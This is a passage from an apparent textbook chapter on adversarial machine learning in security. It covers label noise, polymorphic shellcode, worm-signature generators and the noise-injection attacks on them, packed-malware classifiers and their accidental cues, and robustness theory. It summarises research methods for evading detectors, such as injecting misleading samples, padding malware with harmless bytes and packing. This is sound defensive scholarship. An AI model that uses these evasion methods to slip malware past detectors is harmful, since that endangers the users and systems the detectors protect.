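Most of the successful adversarial images lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation, as the theorem would predict. The network learned the correctly labelled examples early and the mislabelled ones later, so stopping training early reduced its vulnerability.

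Adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs altered by an attack, also reduced memorisation. When Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, an ordinary network fitted the whole training set. An adversarially trained network got 997 training examples wrong, 994 of which had random labels. It still fitted most of the random labels, though, because 15% of MNIST is several thousand images.

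Adversarially trained models also tended to ignore rare examples with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, test accuracy fell from 95.25% with ordinary training to 92.77% with weak adversarial training and 81.62% with a stronger version. A malware detector might similarly ignore a new family with few samples. Sanyal and colleagues also attribute vulnerability to networks learning boundaries that are too simple, so clean labels do not guarantee robustness.

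### How much the theorem explains

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, called the first theorem's assumptions extremely strong. It is not clear that real data, or even MNIST, contain dense balls that each hold a single class. They proved a version without this requirement. Choose any bounded (and closed) region *C* of feature space, let μ(*C*) be the share of the data inside it, and let *N* be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If

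*m* ≥ (8*N*/(μ(*C*)η)) ln(2*N*/δ)

then every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial error of at least μ(*C*)/4 at distance ρ, again with probability at least 1 − δ. If *C* contains all the data, the adversarial error is at least 25%.

The new theorem covers far more kinds of data, but it may require an impossible number of examples because the number of balls can grow exponentially with the number of features. Paleka and Sanyal roughly estimate that MNIST would need more than 10⁷⁸⁴ training images, whereas experiments already showed a strong effect with 50,000.

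Closing this gap requires further assumptions, not just a better proof. Paleka and Sanyal constructed data for which some classifier fits exponentially many noisy labels yet stays robust, because it misclassifies only a tiny region around each wrong label. They suspect that real networks are more vulnerable because training favours functions that misclassify larger regions. They conjecture this for simple networks and cite a related result by Dohmatob (2021) for a large class of networks, in a setting where even the best classifier makes errors.

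Paleka and Sanyal also compared accidental label noise with poisoning. One adversary chooses which mislabelled points to insert, while the other flips labels at random. The random adversary causes at least half as much adversarial error as the poisoner if it has somewhat more training data (by a logarithmic factor) and may alter inputs by twice the distance. In this worst case, a poisoner therefore gains little by choosing the points carefully.

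In experiments on CIFAR-10, networks trained on labels from human annotators, about 9% of which were wrong, were almost as robust as networks trained on the original labels. Random errors at the same rate did more harm. The human errors tended to fall on unusual images, which had few other images nearby.

By the same reasoning, mislabeling an isolated piece of malware should give other attackers little help, but mislabeling one member of a large family could do more damage because many other members may need only a small change to resemble it.

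## Why does signature matching miss adversarial drift?

A hand-written signature has no training labels to corrupt, so the errors described above cannot weaken it. But it stays the same until somebody edits it, and an attacker can evade it with a tiny change. The phrase signature described earlier flags every message that contains "urgent prize transfer". If the spammer writes "urgent prize money transfer" instead, the signature accepts the message. The six-word filter still gives the message a score of 3.4, because "money" is not in its vocabulary.

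### No warning before a miss

Each ordinary word the spammer added lowered the six-word filter's score, but the filter accepted the message only after the third word. If the spammer also sent the earlier versions, a defender who recorded the scores could notice spam moving towards the threshold.

A signature leaves no such trail, because "Urgent prize money transfer" gets the same result as "See you at lunch". Suppose a spammer sends 1,000 messages a month and gradually rewords them, and no honest message contains the phrase:

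| Month | Spam sent | Matches | Matches that are spam | Spam that matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 900 | 100% | 90% |
| February | 1,000 | 400 | 100% | 40% |
| March | 1,000 | 20 | 100% | 2% |

Every match is correct in all three months, so a defender who checks only the alerts will find nothing wrong. The number of matches falls, but it would also fall if the spammer had given up. Retesting the signature on stored January mail does not help either, because it will match the same 900 messages every time.

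### Counting the versions

Polymorphism produces new versions much faster than anyone can write exact signatures for them. Suppose a program has ten places where its author can choose among four equivalent forms, such as four ways of setting a counter to zero. The number of versions is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

Suppose an attacker can write each of ten places in a malicious file in four forms, which gives 4^10, or about 1.05 million, versions. A file hash covers one version, so a thousand hashes cover less than 0.1% of them. If the attacker picks versions at random and the defender adds a hash for every copy that turns up, the defender needs about 727,000 copies to cover half the versions. An eleventh place with four forms would quadruple the number of versions.

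A pattern that lists the alternatives does far better, because an analyst who knows all four forms at each of the ten places can cover every version with one rule. But if the attacker adds a fifth form at each place, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 versions, and the old rule covers only 10.7% of them. The analyst can extend the rule only after somebody has found the new forms.

### How varied can attack code be?

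Encryption lets an attacker change nearly the whole program at once. Shellcode is code that an attacker injects into a running program through a software flaw. Attackers often disguise it by encrypting it with a new key each time and putting a short decoder in front, which decrypts the rest when it runs. The decoder has to stay unencrypted so that the computer can run it. If all decoders had something in common, one signature could catch them all.

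Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007), in *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*, looked for such common features. They took six programs that disguise shellcode, known as polymorphic engines, and used each to produce 10,000 versions of the same code. They then measured how much the decoders varied. One part of the measure is the spread of the decoders' bytes:

Ψ = (1/*n*) Σ √λᵢ

*n* is the decoder's length in bytes, and the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which measure how much the decoders vary in each independent direction. Φ is the average distance between two decoders, reduced if some bytes are the same in all of them. Song and colleagues multiplied Ψ by Φ and divided by the same product for random bytes, so an engine whose decoders vary as much as random data scores 1.

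The scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.91. The two weakest engines left large identical blocks in every decoder, and a third, CLET, scored 0.63 but always left the same nine bytes. A signature could use these traces, but they differed between engines, so a signature for one engine would not catch the others. The strongest engine, ADMmutate, left only four constant bytes, which Song and colleagues considered too few for a signature.

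Song and colleagues also searched for short pieces of code that change nearby memory, as a decoder must. Their program generated ten-byte strings, ran each in an emulator, and varied the successful ones to find more. After several weeks it had found about two million, with no sign of running out. These were spread widely over the space of possible strings, and their bytes were distributed almost evenly. The researchers concluded that covering thirty-byte decoders could take on the order of 2²⁴⁰ signatures.

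This number is an extrapolation, not a count of decoders. There are 2²⁴⁰ strings of thirty bytes, so a list of that many different signatures would flag every string, harmless or not. Two million successes are also a tiny fraction of the 2⁸⁰ strings of ten bytes. The search showed that such code takes many different forms, but not that it fills most of the space. Real decoders also have to do more than the short strings in the test.

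Good evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a short list of byte patterns cannot be expected to cover decoders from engines that analysts have not yet studied. Song and colleagues thought the same variety would also make malicious code hard to model statistically, and recommended modelling normal content instead. They did not tell defenders to abandon signatures immediately.

### What undecidability does and does not imply

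In the 1980s, Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. Lakhotia and Singh (2003) stress in *Challenges in Getting 'Formal' with Viruses* that no amount of computing power would change this.

Suppose a perfect virus detector exists. Somebody could then write a program that runs the detector on its own code, spreads if the detector classifies it as harmless, and does nothing if the detector classifies it as a virus. The detector is wrong either way, so it cannot be perfect.

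Therefore, every detector misclassifies at least one program or never finishes analysing it. The theorem does not establish how common such programs are, and it does not make any particular virus undetectable. An analyst who finds such a program can add its hash to the detector. The updated detector will then fail on some other program, but that program may exist only in the proof.

A detector can also avoid one kind of error completely by accepting more of the other. For example, a computer that runs only programs from a correct list of approved software never runs a virus, but it blocks harmless programs that are not on the list.

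The theorem applies to learned classifiers too, so it doesn't favor them over signatures. It also doesn't explain drift, since it would hold even if attackers never changed anything. A result attributed to Spinellis is closer to practice because it covers only viruses of bounded length. Song and colleagues report that reliably identifying such viruses is NP-complete when they rewrite themselves. The problem can therefore be solved in principle, but no known method is efficient in every case.

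Matching a signature is a much easier problem, because a scanner can always determine quickly whether a file contains a given string. But the result may no longer have much to do with whether the file is harmful.

### Learning signatures from samples

Analysts used to need hours or days to write a signature for a new worm, a program that spreads by breaking into other computers over a network. Newsome, Karp and Song (2005) automated this work in *Polygraph*. They argued that worms are easier to recognise than viruses because a worm has to trigger a specific flaw in the program it attacks, whereas a virus that a user runs can disguise all of its bytes. They studied more than fifteen such flaws and found that nearly all required some fixed content, such as keywords of the network protocol or a memory address.

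Polygraph takes a pool of suspicious connections and a pool of harmless ones. It extracts every distinct string of at least two bytes that occurs in enough of the suspicious connections, and calls these strings tokens. From them it can build any of these signatures:

- A conjunction signature requires all the tokens, in any order.
- A token-subsequence signature requires the tokens in a fixed order, with anything between them.
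- A Bayes signature gives each token a score and flags a connection if the total exceeds a threshold, much like the six-word filter.

Polygraph has to avoid patterns that are too loose. In one of the paper's examples, two samples share the letters "o", "n", "e" and "z", scattered in that order, and also the unbroken string "two". The scattered letters would match 54.8% of random 1,000-byte strings. The string "two" would match only about one in 17,000, since it has 998 possible positions and a 1 in 256³ chance at each. Polygraph therefore adds a point for each matching character and subtracts 0.8 for each gap, so the scattered letters score 4 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.6 and "two" scores 3.

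Newsome and colleagues tested the signatures on a worm that they built around a real flaw in the Apache web server, with random bytes wherever the content could vary. They measured false positives on ten days of web traffic, a total of 125,301 connections. All the signatures in this table caught every copy of the worm:

| Signature | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Longest string shared by all copies | 92.5% |
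| Best single string | 0.008% |
| All tokens in any order | 0.0024% |
| All tokens in order | 0.0008% |
| Bayes | 0.008% |

The longest string shared by the worm's copies was part of the protocol and also appears in ordinary web requests, so matching on it flagged nearly everything. Requiring all the tokens in order reduced the false positives to a single connection. The software needed only three copies of the worm to learn a good signature. With two, the signature included strings the copies shared by coincidence, so it missed every new copy.

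The same trade-off applies to spam. In the January mail from the label noise example, "prize" occurred in 37% of spam and 5% of legitimate messages. A signature on that word would still match after any rewording that kept it, but a server with a million legitimate messages a day would withhold 50,000 of them. Requiring "urgent" and "transfer" as well would reduce the false alarms, but the spammer could then evade the signature by dropping any of the three words. Each added requirement makes a signature easier to evade unless the attack cannot work without the required feature.

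### Noise that misleads the software

Polygraph's suspicious pool may mistakenly include harmless connections, or noise. Newsome and colleagues found that the signatures still caught the worm when up to 80% of the pool was ordinary noise. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) showed in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection* that far less noise is enough to make the signatures miss the worm if the attacker designs it.

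In this attack, the worm sends one or two fake connections with each real copy. A fake shares some random strings with its real partner but lacks the content needed to exploit the flaw. To cope with noise, Polygraph groups connections by repeatedly merging the two groups whose shared signature causes the fewest false positives. The random strings are extremely rare in harmless traffic, so Polygraph tends to pair each real copy with its own fake. The resulting signature describes the random strings in that pair and matches no other copy of the worm.

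Attackers need a different method against Bayes signatures, because these use only tokens common across the pool. The fakes also contain overlapping pieces of a string, such as a web browser's name, that appears in 5% to 20% of harmless connections. Each piece becomes a token with its own score. A harmless request containing the whole string matches all of these tokens, so its total score can be higher than the worm's. In one experiment with one fake per real copy, the highest threshold that caught every copy of the worm also flagged 11.74% of harmless connections, and any higher threshold missed every copy.

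Perdisci and colleagues ran the attack 45 times with one set of harmless strings and 20 times with another. They counted a Bayes signature as useless if it flagged more than 1% of harmless connections.

| Signature that the attack made useless | First set, one fake | First set, two fakes | Second set, one fake | Second set, two fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 73.3% | 88.9% | 65% | 95% |
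| Token-subsequence | 60.0% | 73.3% | 40% | 90% |
| Bayes | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| All of them in the same run | 44.4% | 62.2% | 20% | 85% |

The bottom row matters most because a defender could use whichever signature still worked. One fake per copy left the defender with no useful signature in fewer than half the runs, but two usually did. Perdisci and colleagues wrote their own version of Polygraph because the original was not public, so the exact percentages may not apply to it. The attack also depends on getting the fakes into the pool. A system that runs each suspicious input and checks whether it takes over the program would keep them out.

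### Misleading samples with correct labels

In *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) attacked their own earlier system using only correctly labeled samples. In this attack, mentioned at the start, every worm sample carries irrelevant features that the attacker later leaves out. Against a conjunction signature, the attacker can drop these features one at a time. The signature misses every new copy until the defender corrects it, and then the attacker drops another feature. This drift is adversarial because each change responds to the latest signature.

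The attacker can also avoid having to follow the defender's updates. Suppose each copy of the worm contains each of α irrelevant features with probability *p*. After *s* samples, about α*p*ˢ features will have appeared in every sample and entered the signature. A new copy has all of them with probability *p* raised to that number, so the share of copies that the signature misses is

*F*(*s*) = 1 − *p*^(α*p*ˢ)

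The signature improves slowly. With α = 400 and *p* = 0.995, it still contains about 147 irrelevant features after 200 samples and misses 52% of new copies. After 500 samples, it contains about 33 and misses 15%.

Newsome and colleagues modeled a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers while the defender monitored 1,000 internet addresses. In the model, a worm that varied its content but did not try to mislead the software infected about 0.5% of the computers before a correct signature stopped it. Including irrelevant features raised this to 30.5% with the random method and 33% when the attacker dropped them one by one. They assumed that new signatures reached everyone instantly, which favored the defender.

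Polygraph's Bayes signatures withstand an attacker who drops irrelevant features, because they don't require every token and the software sets their threshold from harmless traffic. Newsome and colleagues found a different attack on them. The attacker chooses a set of features that occur together in a small share of harmless requests, and includes only some of them in each copy of the worm. Harmless requests with the whole set then score higher than the worm.

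### How many mistakes an attacker can force

Better software might resist these particular tricks. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) note that pattern extraction is attractive because software can generate and match the signatures efficiently. They ask how well any such method could do against an attacker who prepares misleading content.

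In their model, the correct signature consists of *n* tokens that the attack needs. For each one, the attacker can make other tokens look equally plausible, so the software has *r* candidates for each position and *r*ⁿ possible signatures. The software classifies inputs one at a time and learns the correct label after each, while the attacker chooses inputs to cause as many mistakes as possible.

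Venkataraman and colleagues prove that the attacker can force any deterministic method to make at least

*n* log₂ *r*

mistakes. This is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single out one of *r*ⁿ possibilities. With *n* = 10 and *r* = 4, there are 1,048,576 possible signatures, as many as there were versions of the program in the counting example, and the attacker can force at least 20 mistakes. A method that makes random choices still makes at least half as many on average.

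The bounds get worse if the defender refuses to accept one kind of error:

| What the defender allows | Lower bound on mistakes | With *n* = 10 and *r* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of error | *n* log₂ *r* | 20 |
| No false positives | *n*(*r* − 1) misses | 30 |
| No misses | *r*ⁿ − 1 false positives | 1,048,575 |

Software that must never flag a harmless input has to require every token that might be necessary. Each missed attack may then rule out only one of the 30 false tokens, much as when the attacker drops irrelevant features one at a time. Software that must never miss an attack has to flag anything that fits any remaining candidate signature, and each false positive may rule out only one of the million possible signatures.

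These limits hold whatever kind of function the software uses, so they apply to learned classifiers as well as to lists of required tokens. They are not always serious. Twenty mistakes would be a minor nuisance for a spam filter, but during a worm outbreak many computers could become infected before the software had received twenty corrections. The model also assumes that every label is correct and that the attack's necessary tokens never change. Venkataraman and colleagues note that if the attacker could keep changing those tokens, the software might never find a correct signature.

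The bound is weaker if the attack differs clearly from normal traffic. Let *d* be the largest share of the necessary tokens that occur together in normal traffic. For software that adds up weighted features, as the six-word filter does, the lower bound becomes

log *r* / log(1/*d*)

With *r* = 4, this lower bound is 2 mistakes at *d* = 0.5 and about 13 at *d* = 0.9. The software may make more than two mistakes at *d* = 0.5, but the bound does not rule out a method that learns quickly. The overlap with harmless data therefore matters here, as it did for mimicry.

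### What signatures do well

The work on learned signatures dates from 2005 to 2008 and mostly concerns worms, so its percentages are a poor guide to how many attacks a current product misses. The reasons for keeping signatures depend less on when the research was done. A scanner can look up a hash almost instantly and run slower methods only on files that match nothing. An analyst can read a rule, explain an alert by pointing to the matching text, and correct the rule if it causes a false alarm. With a learned classifier, changing the answer on one file may change the answers on many others.

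Signatures can also be extremely precise. The best signature in the Apache test flagged one harmless connection in 125,301. A classifier with a false positive rate of 1% would have flagged about 1,250. (Researchers can choose a lower rate for a classifier, but it will usually catch fewer attacks as a result.)

Old signatures stay useful as long as old attacks circulate. Many people who send malware did not write it and may not know how to change it. If a defender deleted the signature for an old program because nobody had used it recently, an attacker could send the program again. A signature that still blocks some attacks and takes little computation to check is therefore worth keeping, even if those attacks are a shrinking share of the total.

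### Signatures on what an attacker cannot change

A signature survives drift if it describes something the attack needs. Song and colleagues discuss vulnerability-based signatures, which describe the conditions that trigger a flaw rather than the bytes of one attack. Suppose a server crashes whenever the name in a request is longer than 512 characters. A rule that flags longer names will catch every attack on this flaw, however the attacker encrypts or rewrites the rest of the request. Its false positive rate should be close to zero, because harmless requests with names that long would crash the server too.

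Not every flaw has such a convenient condition. Song and colleagues give the example of Slammer, a worm whose attack essentially had one telltale byte, with the value 4, which harmless data can easily contain. An attack may also have several ways to reach the same flaw. Perdisci and colleagues point out that the supposedly fixed parts can sometimes take many values, and then the copies may have nothing in common.

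Analysts can also be wrong about what an attacker cannot hide. According to *English Shellcode* (2009), security researchers often identify the essential parts of an attack and build defences against them. The paper questions the common belief that attackers cannot reliably hide components such as the decoder.

Spam and ordinary malware have fewer fixed features for a signature to match than attacks on a software flaw do. A spammer must give victims a way to respond, but can change the web address or phone number. An attacker who persuades a user to open a malware file does not have to exploit a flaw, so the attacker can change almost everything about the file.

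### Is "blind" the right word?

A signature that matches a single exact pattern cannot detect adversarial drift, because its output gives no information about the attacks it misses. The same is not entirely true of a whole system of signatures and the people who maintain it.

If a rule requires five fragments and a new file contains four, the scanner could record a near miss without flagging the file. A rise in near misses would suggest that somebody had changed the attack. This turns the rule into a crude score, and it works only if the attacker changes a few fragments at a time. It would not help with a file hash, which cannot match in part.

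If a rule's matches have been steady for months and collapse the day after the defender publishes the rule, the attackers have probably reacted. A gradual fall is much harder to interpret. The defender can look for the missing attacks in user reports or in samples that other detectors flagged, and then write new rules.

How well signature matching works depends on how quickly signatures follow new versions of an attack. If an attacker releases a new version every day and an exact signature follows six hours later, the signature gives users no protection for a quarter of each day. If every victim receives a different version, an exact signature always arrives too late.

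Defenders can measure the loss of coverage with the same kind of time-ordered test they use for classifiers. The later samples must come from a source other than the signatures, or the test will leave out the attacks the signatures missed. The test should count families as well as files, because one polymorphic program could otherwise contribute a million misses.

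## What variation in the inputs can a learned model not generalise over?

A learned classifier may flag a new version of an attack that no signature matches, provided the new version shares something with the training examples and the features record it. Generalising means finding what stays constant within a class while other things vary. How far a classifier can do this depends on the kind of variation:

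- The training data may cover the variation. If the training mail contains "prize" in hundreds of different pitches, a filter can learn to count the word as evidence of spam in a pitch it has never processed.
- The variation may follow a pattern that is missing from the training data. A spammer who writes "pr1ze" gets past a filter that has no weight for that spelling, though people read it without trouble. New examples would help, and so would a step that turns digits back into letters.
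- The variation may remove every sign of harm from the data the model reads. An encrypted attachment can contain a fraudulent offer or a real invoice, and its bytes look random either way. More examples of encrypted attachments would not help.

### When every output is equally likely

For one kind of encryption, a short proof shows that no model can succeed. Write the content *M* as *n* bits and draw a fresh key *K* of *n* bits, with every key equally likely whatever the content. Then combine the two bit by bit, writing 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ:

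*C* = *M* ⊕ *K*

The content 101 with the key 011 gives 110. The content 000 also gives 110, if the key is 110. In general, exactly one key turns a given content *m* into a given output *c*, and that key is *m* ⊕ *c*. Therefore

*P*(*C* = *c* | *M* = *m*) = *P*(*K* = *m* ⊕ *c*) = 1/2ⁿ

The right-hand side does not depend on *m*. Averaging over all harmful contents gives 1/2ⁿ, and so does averaging over all harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem,

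*P*(harmful | *c*) = *P*(harmful)

The total variation distance between the two classes is 0, so any detector that reads only these bytes flags harmful and harmless inputs at the same rate. A large model could memorise the labels of its training outputs, but a new output with a fresh key is independent of the training outputs.

The proof holds only if all its conditions are met. If the attacker uses one key for two files, the key cancels out and *C*₁ ⊕ *C*₂ = *M*₁ ⊕ *M*₂. If harmful files tend to be shorter than harmless ones, a detector can use the length of the output as evidence, because this encryption preserves length. A detector that has the key can decrypt the files.

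### What packers leave visible

Packed malware rarely meets those conditions. Some packers only compress the program or use weak encryption. If a packer repeats a key of *k* bytes along the whole file, for example, then

*c*ᵢ ⊕ *c*ᵢ₊ₖ = *m*ᵢ ⊕ *m*ᵢ₊ₖ

and patterns in the original program survive in the differences between bytes. A strong cipher such as AES also uses a short key, so the proof does not strictly apply to it. In practice the effect is much the same, because nobody knows a feasible way to tell properly encrypted AES output from random bytes without the key.

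The unpacking code must stay readable, like the decoders of encrypted shellcode, and the key is often in the file. The file may therefore contain everything needed to recover the program, but a model that counts byte sequences cannot realistically learn decryption from labelled examples. Running the program is easier, which is one reason to use detectors that observe behaviour. Even when the program runs, the most complex packers decrypt only a fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction.

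### Do classifiers detect harm or packing?

Packing is an unreliable sign of malware because software companies also pack their programs, to protect their code or prevent licence abuse. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) reports data from a security company in which 75% of malicious files were packed, but so were up to 50% of harmless ones. On such data, a detector that flagged exactly the packed files would miss 25% of the malware and wrongly flag up to half of the harmless files.

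Static classifiers read a file without running it. To find out what they learn, Aghakhani and colleagues collected 50,724 Windows programs: 4,396 harmless and unpacked, 12,647 harmless and packed, and 33,681 malicious and packed. They discarded files whose labels differed between sources. They then ran the collection through nine packers, which produced about 291,000 further files (no packer worked on every program). Each file had 56,543 features, including byte sequences, text strings, header fields and imported functions. The reported results are for random forests, which combine many decision trees.

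A classifier trained on unpacked harmless files and packed malware did well on new files of the same two kinds, with a false positive rate of 2.64%, but the rate rose to 23.40% on packed harmless files. A more extreme test used harmless files from four packers and malware from the other five for training, then swapped the packers. Accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, far worse than guessing, because the classifier had learned to recognise the packers.

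Better training data removed much of this bias. When the classifier was trained only on packed files, with files from the nine packers in both classes, its false positive rate was 12.24% and it missed 11.16% of malware. Packers evidently leave some useful information in place. UPX keeps one imported function from each library that the original program used, and imported functions alone gave 89% accuracy on files packed with it. Many packers also leave the Rich header, a record of the tools that built the program. These traces help to separate the two classes, but they may have nothing to do with what the program does.

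Aghakhani and colleagues then left one packer at a time out of training:

| Packer in the test | False positive rate after training on that packer alone | False positive rate after training on the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| Petite | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| MPRESS | 8.1% | 5.4% |
| Themida | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| PELock | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| UPX | 4.0% | 11.2% |
| Obsidium | 5.5% | 17.4% |
| tElock | 6.1% | 43.7% |
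| PECompact | 9.9% | 47.5% |
| kkrunchy | 9.4% | 83.1% |

For four packers, what the classifier learned from the others carried over almost completely. It did worst on kkrunchy, which strips out the version information that most packers keep and that the classifier had come to rely on. Malware authors often write their own packers, so a test on files from the wild matters more. A classifier trained on the nine packers missed about 42% of the packed malware in the original collection.

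The researchers also wrote a packer that encrypts the entire program with AES under a random key. The classifier, when trained and tested on the packer's output, still reached 72.67% accuracy because the harmless programs were larger and encryption preserved the difference. Without file size and a related measure of randomness, accuracy fell to 56.85%. The remaining advantage over chance came from how the researchers had selected features, and accuracy was 50% when they repeated the selection on balanced data.

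Commercial products did no better on packed files. In February 2019, Aghakhani and colleagues submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious files from each packer to VirusTotal. They examined six engines that, according to their makers, used machine learning on static features only. These engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the harmless files. For every engine and packer, the shares of harmless and malicious files flagged differed by at most two percentage points, so the verdicts barely distinguished between the two. VirusTotal discourages using its service to compare products, and the engines have had years to change since. But such a consistent pattern is hard to explain unless the engines were reacting to packing. That reaction may also cause some of the errors in labels taken from VirusTotal.

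By contrast, *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Malware Classification* (2023) found that static models coped with off-the-shelf packers in malware from a commercial feed, though it warned that newer protection tools could target such models. The results are compatible if the 2023 study's training data covered the packers in its test data. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (2020) states that classification can work on packed files if the packers are not too novel and the training data represent them properly.

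Detecting packing seems to generalise better than detecting packed malware. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) reports that models trained on a diverse set of known packers also detected many kinds of packing they had not been trained on. Packed files may well have more in common with one another than packed malware samples do.

### Accidental cues

An accidental cue is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but is not part of what makes an input harmful. Security researchers also call this a spurious correlation, and *Bias in the Shadows* (2026), a paper on encrypted network traffic, calls a model's reliance on one a shortcut. In the six-word filter, the word "regards" is an accidental cue because a polite sign-off does not make a message honest.

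In *Beyond the Wrapper*, Mohammed and Zhang (2026) looked for accidental cues in malware classifiers using Aghakhani and colleagues' original dataset. They built six training mixes, each half packed malware and half harmless files, and raised the packed share of the harmless files from 0% to 100% across the mixes. They trained a neural network five times on each mix. They then used a tool called TRUSTEE to approximate each network with a small decision tree and inspected the features the tree used.

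When no harmless file was packed, the top feature in four of the five runs was the byte string "QQSV", which was in 3,018 of the 4,396 harmless files and fewer than 400 of the malicious ones. Those bytes are four machine instructions that a common Microsoft compiler produces, and packing hides them. Including packed harmless files fixed that bias in the data, but the trees then relied mostly on another convenient cue, byte sequences from digital certificates. They still did so when every file was packed.

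Mohammed and Zhang estimate that 85% to 90% of the important features reflected artefacts such as packing and certificates. That figure depends on their own judgement of which features describe behaviour. Certificates are a debatable example, since legitimate companies sign their software more often than malware authors do. However, the classifier only detected the presence of certificate bytes, which does not prove that the signature is valid.

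The evidence that other models behave the same way is weaker. For the mix without packed harmless files, the paper lists the same top features for a second type of classifier, with importance scores identical to three decimal places, which looks like a copying error. On another dataset, EMBER, one feature received all the importance in two of the three runs listed. This may mean only that the tree was too simple to describe a classifier with over 95% accuracy.

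Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, examined MalConv and BBDNN, two neural networks that read a program's raw bytes. They used integrated gradients, a method that moves step by step from an empty file to the real one and measures how much each byte contributes to the change in the score. They then squared these contributions and calculated what share of the total came from the program's code and what share came from places that should not matter, such as the padding a compiler leaves between sections.

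| Network | Files | Code | Padding | Old DOS header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv | Harmless | 54% | 26% | 5% |
| MalConv | Malicious | 51% | 9% | 7% |
| BBDNN | Harmless | 48% | 41% | 2% |
| BBDNN | Malicious | 55% | 11% | 3% |

Code had the largest share in every row, so these networks did not rely on accidental features alone. But padding accounted for a good deal of the verdict on harmless files, and attackers can modify padding without changing what a program does. The test used only 420 files. All the harmless ones came from one folder of a new Windows 11 installation, so the padding may partly reflect how Microsoft builds its software.

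No automatic test can determine which cues are accidental. In a 2023 keynote, *Trustworthy AI… for Systems Security*, Cavallaro attributed the difficulty to the gap between a program and the features that represent it. A byte sequence has no obvious meaning on its own, so people had to trace "QQSV" back to the compiler before they could judge whether it was accidental.

### Why robustness can take more data

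A classifier can also fail when its features are informative and its training data are unbiased. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for a simple model of data with *d* features:

*x* = *y*θ + σ*g*

The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, θ is the average input of the +1 class, and *g* is independent, normally distributed noise in each feature. θ has length √*d*, where *d* is the number of features, so a typical entry is about 1 in size. The scale of the noise, σ, is at most a constant times *d*^(1/4). Each feature can therefore be very noisy, but there are many of them. The attacker may change every feature by up to ε, and the robust error is the probability that some allowed change makes the classifier wrong.

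One training example is enough for an ordinary error of at most 1%. For robust error that low, a number of examples proportional to

ε²√*d*

is enough when ε is between ¼*d*^(−1/4) and ¼. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that with fewer than about ε²√*d*/log *d* examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half when θ is drawn at random. A classifier that gives every input the same label does as well as that.

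Numbers make the reason easier to follow. Take 10,000 features with θ equal to +1 or −1 in each, σ = 5 and ε = 0.5. The attacker can then change a feature by only a tenth of its normal variation. The classifier averages its training examples, after reversing the signs of those labelled −1, and uses the result as its weights. In the table, a positive score means a correct verdict:

| Training examples | Average score before the attack | Average fall in score | Altered inputs misclassified |
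|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 20,300 | Nearly all |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10,800 | About 70% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 7,500 | Under 1% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | Almost none |

The error on unaltered inputs is below 0.1% in every row. With one example, each weight is mostly noise. On ordinary inputs, this noise mostly cancels out across the 10,000 features, but an attacker can push every feature against its weight so that the small changes add up. Averaging more examples reduces the noise in the weights, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

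The lower bound covers every algorithm because of what the training data leave uncertain. After a few examples, the best available prediction for each class is a wide cloud of possible inputs, and the centres of the two clouds are close together. If the attacker can move both centres to the same point, no classifier can separate the classes. One fixed shift per class is enough, so the attacker does not need to know which classifier the defender chose. (An attacker who controls only the harmful inputs would have to move them twice as far.)

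The number of extra training examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed features that are always +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but first rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values removes the problem, because a change smaller than 1 cannot alter the rounded value. Rounding helped on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, a network trained to resist attacks classified about 87% of ordinary test images correctly but only 47% of attacked ones, although it had fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly.

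The theorem shows that high accuracy on ordinary data is poor evidence of robustness, even when nothing is wrong with the data. However, these results do not give a sample size for malware detectors. A spammer adds whole words, not tenths of a word, so rounding is no defence, and a malware author may change a few features drastically while leaving others alone.

### How far each kind of detector reaches

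A byte signature for a malicious program stops matching once a packer encrypts the bytes it describes. When Aghakhani and colleagues left one packer out of the training data, their classifiers still caught at least 95% of the malware from that packer, though sometimes with an unacceptable number of false alarms. An analyst could write a signature for the packer's visible unpacking code, but it would also flag every harmless program from the same packer. A classifier makes the same mistake if its training data contain no packed harmless files, and adding such files can correct it.

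That broader generalisation gave little protection against deliberate evasion. Aghakhani and colleagues tested a classifier trained on a careful mix of packed and unpacked files. They took 2,494 malicious files that it detected and added byte sequences and strings that were more common in harmless files, without changing what the programs did. After an average of about 34 additions per file, the classifier accepted 2,483 of the files as harmless.

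*Adversarial Detection of Flash Malware* (2017) distinguishes weaknesses of the learning algorithm from weaknesses of the features. Data nullification is a weakness of the features, so a signature written on the same features would fail too. With packed malware, however, defenders can examine the program after it unpacks itself, when an old signature may match again and a classifier can use the original code. In the three malware families that Singh and colleagues studied, that code had hardly changed in years.

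## How do attackers evade detectors in practice?

In the experiments described so far, researchers played the attacker. They often knew a detector's features, had a copy of its model or could send it thousands of queries. Criminals usually have less information and access, and their evasions only have to reach some victims. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against learned detectors, and that this is why security companies have not prioritised defences against more elaborate attacks.

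### Phishing pages that confused a detector

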